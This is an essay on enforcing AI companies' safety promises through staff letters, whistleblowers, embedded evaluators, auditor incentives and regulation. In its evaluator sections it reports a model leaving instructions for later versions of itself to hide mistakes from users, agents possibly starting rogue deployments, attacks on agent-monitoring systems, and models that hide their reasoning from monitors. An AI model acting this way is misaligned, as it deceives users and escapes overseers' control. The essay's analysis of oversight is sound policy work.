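A board committee can stop a release only if somebody tells it what is wrong with the model, and the people who know are usually the employees who train, test and secure it. If managers ignore their warnings, these employees can go to the board, speak in public, refuse the work or resign.

### Why staff could enforce a promise but often don't

Employees can see a company cutting corners long before outsiders do. In October 2026 twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their letter, which drew on an account in the New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring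 its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

AI companies also depend on people they cannot easily replace. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now* that staff pressure works partly because companies fear employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. But the employees who notice a broken safety promise may not be the ones the company most fears losing. Losing a safety evaluator would probably disrupt a product launch less than losing the engineers who know how to train the model.

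Complaining inside the company is the safest option, but it may achieve little. According to The Indian Express, some of the OpenAI staff who warned senior leaders and the board about lax security came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Employees who consider objecting in public face a free-rider problem like the one companies face with each other. Suppose an employee would lose $1 million in shares if the company dismissed her, and she puts the chance of dismissal at one in five if she objects. Her expected loss from objecting is $200,000, even if the law gives her some protection as a whistleblower. If she succeeds, everyone the model might have harmed benefits, including colleagues who kept quiet, so each employee would prefer that somebody else object.

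### Granovetter's hundred people

Employees take less risk when they act together, but somebody still has to go first. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they join in. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies equally to a staff letter.

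Suppose a company has 100 employees with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs first. The employee with a threshold of 1 then signs, which makes two signatures, enough for the employee with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 have signed.

If the second employee's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first employee still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two signatures and sees only one. The letter ends with a single signature, although 99 of the 100 employees are as willing to sign as before. A chief executive who judged employees' opinions by counting signatures would badly misread them.

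If just one former employee had also signed the letter, the two people with a threshold of 2 would have signed, and everybody else would have followed. An organiser could also have collected signatures in private, promising to publish the letter only if all 100 signed. Everyone would have accepted, because nobody's threshold is above 99. Mild wording or a famous early signatory can help by lowering thresholds.

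Fear of reprisal raises employees' thresholds. If every employee in the original company needed one more signature than before, nobody would sign first. The company could get the same result by dismissing only the employee with a threshold of 0, since the other 99 would all be waiting for someone else to sign. The model is too simple in that real employees care who has signed as well as how many, and a respected manager's name may count for more than those of ten junior employees.

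### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the number later reached about 4,000. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

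In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The employees won much of what they asked for, but Google let the contract run to its end, and the principles allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training.

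The signatories were less than 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They had some advantages that other protesters lack, because they were objecting to a single contract with an expiry date, which Google could drop without damaging its main business.

The pledge may have cost Google business in one case. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

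By 2024 Google was less tolerant of protest than it had been in 2018. In April employees occupied some of its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google dismissed 28 people within days and more afterwards. Google said they had disrupted work. Signing a letter, as employees did in 2018, does not disrupt work, so the comparison is imperfect.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons.

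The text had lasted six years and eight months. Employees had won a published rule but no say in whether to change it, whereas the unions in Bangladesh were parties to the garment agreement and could press for its renewal. More than half of the roughly 183,000 people Alphabet employed at the end of 2024 must have joined after the protest. The company had also cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which gave the remaining employees more reason to worry about their own.

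### OpenAI's staff letter and its exit terms

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how much power a united staff can have. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

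Signing the letter carried unusually little risk. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who left, senior executives had signed, and many employees owned shares whose value depended on the company staying together. The employees were also opposing the board, the one body with the authority to hold OpenAI's management to its mission. Their complaint was reasonable, since the board had barely explained its decision. Even so, employees who could make managers keep a safety promise by threatening to quit can use the same threat to remove the people whose job is to enforce it.

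Transformer names four people who appear not to have signed. They include Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, and Jan Leike, who did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024.

OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, and departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI after he left. The clause gave former employees a financial reason to stay silent, when they should otherwise be among the first to sign a critical letter because they no longer have a job to lose.

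OpenAI dropped the clause and the threat to take back shares after the terms became public in May 2024. VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports that the company called the terms inappropriate and that dropping them made the next open letter possible.

That letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", appeared on 4 June. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes the letter's claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Its thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and to stop punishing criticism. All the current OpenAI employees among them withheld their names.

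Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The lack of detail made the warning hard to assess, but the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. After OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause, former employees could say that they had lost trust in the company, but they still could not publish the documents that might have persuaded others.

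### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which was published in July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. One early version had 1,171 signatories, and by the autumn there were more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research across the industry.

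The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. Andrew Trask, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, divided the number of signatories by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind. The headcounts are rough, and the differences may reflect how risky it was to sign as well as what employees thought of the letter, since Anthropic's chief executive had signed it too.

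Mowshowitz attributes much of the support to careful wording, which let people sign without believing that development should slow down yet or accepting any particular view of how bad the danger was. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a planned response to panic in a crisis.

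John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. In Granovetter's terms, a worried employee who had seen only one or two worried colleagues could now see more than a thousand.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the 2026 letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when Gold (2026) reported the responses in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Agreeing was easy for the companies because the request was addressed to the government, so they could endorse the whole letter without changing anything they did. In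 2018, by contrast, Google's staff had asked their own employer to give up a contract.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026. Jasmine Wang had signed the July letter and, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), coined the term "pacing". Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led a well-known paper on how reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works can reveal misbehaviour. They had been urging OpenAI not to build models that hide this reasoning.

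The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led up to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an outside safety group, was the leaker. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

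Each of the three gives a different account of the reason.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | OpenAI had made him its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
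| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

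OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved Signal, that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

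The public evidence is not enough to show which account is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, and Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its staff should share with METR. Spying is a real danger too, and in October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. An employer may also have legal and ethical reasons not to publish what it knows about former staff. But OpenAI has not described the larger breach even in general terms, and the reasons the three say they heard are hard to reconcile.

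Both accounts could also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken employees. It would help to know whether other staff who used disappearing messages for work kept their jobs. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

The dismissals could frighten other employees whichever account is right. Balesni says in CNBC (2026) that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has surveyed the staff. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may have stayed silent because they were afraid or because they trusted the company's decision.

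The lack of a clear reason probably makes the fear worse. Employees who know which rule a colleague broke can avoid breaking it and still speak up, but those who don't know may avoid outside safety groups altogether. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with such groups, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In November, one group, Apollo Research, accepted terms that require its assessors to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without prior approval, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

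### What resignations achieve

Employees who resign in protest give outsiders information that is easier to believe because they gave up their jobs. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, for example, he revealed that his team had struggled to get computing power, but his resignation did not save the team.

A resignation can have more effect when people are already paying attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and publicly warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing soon afterwards. The attack, the July letter and political pressure also pushed toward pacing, so nobody can say how much Coxon's resignation contributed.

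Most departures are quieter. OpenAI had about 30 people working on the safety of highly advanced AI, and only about 16 remained by August 2024, according to Kokotajlo. He says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave together, and they got what they wanted within days. A company can prevent a threatened walkout by giving in, but it has less reason to meet the demands of employees who have already left.

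The economist Albert Hirschman described another problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, and they would also have complained most effectively. In the threshold example, they are the employees who would sign first. If those with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 resign, the remaining 97 all need to see at least three signatures before signing, so nobody signs the next letter.

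Some of the expertise OpenAI lost still helps safety elsewhere. Leike and Schulman both moved to safety research at Anthropic, although Schulman later left. But a researcher at Anthropic cannot check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that those who stayed at OpenAI also found it harder to publish research on the risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

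Frequent changes in the staff responsible for a safety promise make it easier to forget why the promise was worded as it was and what earlier tests found. OpenAI's preparedness team lost its first head in July 2024, when the company moved him to other research. His successor had left the post by April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI then put its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, in charge of governing this work. The company said rotation would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but a leader who objects to a release may have left the role before the next model is ready.

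## Can outside evaluators do the work of a central body?

An employee who exposes a broken safety promise risks her job, but an embedded evaluator, who can see some of the same records, works for another organisation. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and by the end of November each company had some at work or under contract.

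### What the two chief executives promised

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-level access. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

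Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take those secrets to a rival. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and one person said its position had softened by 8 October.

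The worry about secrets has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would have protected secrets but made it harder for evaluators to compare companies, which a central body can do and a company's own employees can't. METR now works with both companies, so they do not seem to have applied such a ban to whole organisations.

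### Anthropic's three tiers

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

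Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Excluding model architecture could matter for safety. If Anthropic adopted a technique that reveals less of a model's thinking, like the one reported in GPT-6 Astra, METR could notice from the model's output that its reasoning had become harder to follow, but might not be able to tell why or whether the next model would be worse.

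METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. CNA describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Amodei's promise about editorial control therefore holds for METR but not for SecureBio. Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. But it could correct any mistakes a newcomer makes by commenting on a draft, without the power to block it.

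### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and gave each its own subject.

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. A second assessment would test the monitors themselves.
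- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes from users. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports this finding and says that OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons.

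*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. Under these rules, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend to speed up a training run. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI block a true account of an event that left no records.

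These terms improve on what OpenAI allowed a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary METR published.

### Did OpenAI do what Altman promised?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI staff's internal messages on Slack. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

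OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about what they learn informally. The company calls its agreements with assessors a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for an outside assessment of each signatory's controls.

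Mowshowitz thinks the agreements may satisfy the accord but do not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention in its announcement. He and the other critics are right if "employee-like access" has its ordinary meaning. Employees can ask a colleague an unplanned question or come across an argument in another team's messages, and people often discover problems that way.

But narrow access can still be detailed. OpenAI says it gives assessors source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) where an evaluation needs them. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. For a question about that run, such access may be more useful than a staff pass and a Slack account. OpenAI could still widen evaluators' access in a later phase, but two months after Altman made his promise, the company had not yet fulfilled it.

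### How much can a dozen people check?

Anthropic's METR team and OpenAI's Apollo team have six people each. INPO, by comparison, sent about twenty to inspect a single nuclear site.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and a process developed over decades. He expects the six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that comes with it.

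Small teams have nonetheless found faults. In March 2026 one METR employee reported on three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research reported on doing the same at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. If one person can find such faults in three weeks, there are probably more, so a small team's failure to find any would be weak evidence that a system has none.

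Evaluators also need time to notice what data they haven't been given. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

Government testers can face similar problems. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that its own tests had confirmed this version blocked every serious cyber "jailbreak" (a way round the safeguards to get help with hacking) that the company had verified.

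The nearest thing to industry-wide monitoring was METR's pilot in February and March 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

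The companies had no right to approve that report. But METR tried not to invite safety comparisons between them, whereas INPO showed each utility's grades to the chief executives of all the others. Without such comparisons, a company behind its rivals feels less pressure to catch up.

A central body would also check whether companies keep their commitments. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying how its models behave and how well the company can detect misbehaviour. None of them is assessing whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, for example by giving the Safety Advisory Group enough time to review a model. METR has a broader role at Anthropic, where it can report on the company's practices as well as its models.

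### What can an evaluator do about a bad result?

Evaluators put pressure on companies mainly by publishing their findings, and METR has already done this with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and how little the answers revealed about overall risk.

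Anthropic gave METR much wider access five months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. METR published a review of the equivalent section of the August report on 5 November. This one case doesn't show that a company would be as tolerant of a finding that threatened a major product, but it is better evidence of independence than a contract clause.

The reported terms do not let evaluators fine a company or delay a release. Evaluators can also publish too late. If a four-month assessment like Apollo's had started on the day OpenAI first warned about Astra, it would have ended about three months after the model's release began.

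A critical report hurts a company only if somebody acts on it. An insurer and a regulator backed INPO's grades. An AI company's customers might leave after a bad report, but they may care more about how well a model works for them than about its danger to everyone else.

Who can end these arrangements matters almost as much. In METR's pilot, any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its private information. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without the report's readers knowing it had taken part. The reported terms of the newer agreements do not cover early termination. Even if neither company can end an agreement early, either can decline to renew one, and in Apollo's case that decision will come after only four months.

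Evaluators can also resign, but threatening to do so would carry little weight unless they could explain why in public. A fixed term of several years and a duty to announce any early ending would make it harder for a company to drop an evaluator after a bad report.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which they bill use. It has substantial funding from other sources. METR sought about $5 million from donors for each of its main areas of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

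METR still depends on the companies for access. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot, including its decision to let companies leave silently. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

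The evaluators faced similar pressure in the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood changed the emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI, and said the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their judgement. They said OpenAI's redactions and their own edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their concern about deterring companies was reasonable, but it means a company can influence an evaluator without paying or threatening it. A body with a legal or contractual right to enter would have less reason to hold back.

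Some of the other evaluators have commercial interests. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint effort to bring Claude to large companies and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff in using it. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore damage a product that its parent company helps customers adopt. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

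Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. If that is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay separate, but it still has a customer to please.

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters (in the report carried by The Indian Express) that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If evaluators know that a company can replace them next time, the company can influence them without making threats.

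More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR added its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe those limits. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows similar openness but does not meet METR's proposal on private interviews.

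Others are trying to write common standards. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched one such organisation, AVERI, in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's proposal for four levels of assurance in audits of AI companies. If companies accepted these levels, readers could tell a brief review from a thorough one, but AVERI cannot make any company seek a particular level.

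### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution during three visits a year and sent the results to the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so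 some auditors were probably not taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
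3. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, and each reading had a 20 per cent chance of such a check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate the checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than an implausibly clean result. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore could not explain the improvement, and the problem was mainly the incentives.

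Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central fund or the repeat visits. They found non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

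AI evaluators differ from Gujarat's auditors in ways that should make them more honest. METR takes no fee and has published criticism of a company that gives it access, so the 29 per cent figure cannot be used to estimate how often it would wrongly clear a company. But judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke. Gujarat's auditors had to report a number that somebody else could check against a legal limit, whereas AI evaluators often have to decide whether an argument about risk is convincing. Bias in that decision would be harder to detect than a false reading.

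Two of the four changes would be fairly easy to copy. AI companies could pay into a common fund, as the Brennan Center proposed after the election accord, and a board they did not control could assign the evaluators. For repeat checks, a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same saved copies of a model. OpenAI already has METR and Apollo looking for related kinds of misbehaviour, so it could ask each to repeat some of the other's work.

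Even so, honest auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could fine a plant, close it or cut off its water and electricity. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their pollution because they knew the regulator would now get more reliable readings. METR and Apollo can publish what they find, but under their agreements neither reports to anyone with comparable powers.

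## What changes when the law stands behind a voluntary promise?

The law backed Gujarat's auditors, and governments can also support a company's own safety promises in three main ways. They can threaten to write rules if companies don't restrain themselves, punish companies that make false claims about safety, or require each company to follow a policy it chose itself.

### Restraint that keeps a law away

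Regulatory threat is the prospect that government will impose rules if voluntary measures fail. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled its effects in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. Companies can prevent the lobbying by cutting just enough pollution that a law would no longer be worth the effort.

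Suppose that a strict law would be worth $100 million to the people living near some factories, and that campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. Voluntary cuts worth $70 million to them would be enough to stop the campaign. If campaigning cost $90 million, cuts worth $10 million would be enough. If it cost more than $100 million, the factories would not need to cut anything.

Both sides can gain from voluntary restraint, because residents avoid the cost of a campaign and factories avoid the strictest part of the law. But residents also get less protection than the law would have given them, and a company may restrain itself precisely to get that result.

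Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the theory on state figures for toxic releases. They used membership of conservation groups to measure how easily residents could organise, and found that releases fell faster in states with more members. This fits the theory, although states with many conservationists may also have had stricter inspectors or customers who cared more about pollution.

The theory applies better to equipment than to promises, because a factory will probably keep using a filter it has installed even after campaigners stop pressing it, while a company that has only announced a policy can drop it once the threat has passed.

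Six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, when the threat of regulation was growing. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed two bills on AI safeguards. The accord could therefore have been an easy way to weaken the case for a law. But the companies signed it with a president who had tried to block state AI laws, so they may have been more interested in pleasing him.

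### Inspections, threats and graded penalties

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined what makes companies keep a promise to police themselves, studying American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to facilities that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Some facilities accepted and committed to self-policing, but not all of them followed through.

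Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. One possible reason is that a company that promises something to escape a particular punishment loses interest once the threat passes, while a company that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to keep its records in order. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

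Regulators did not choose at random which facilities to inspect or threaten, so part of the difference may come from the facilities themselves. The facilities were also promising to obey an existing law, whereas an AI company usually promises to do more than the law requires. The result is still discouraging for AI, because AI companies in 2026 faced many explicit threats but almost no routine government inspection.

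In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion and punishment in a pyramid of enforcement. A regulator starts at the bottom with advice and persuasion. If a company keeps resisting, the regulator moves up to warning letters, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of a licence, and it moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom because companies know the penalties at the top. A regulator may never dare to close a company if that is its only penalty, and a stubborn company has little to fear from letters alone. The nuclear industry had something like this pyramid, with private criticism from its own institute at the bottom and a federal shutdown at the top.

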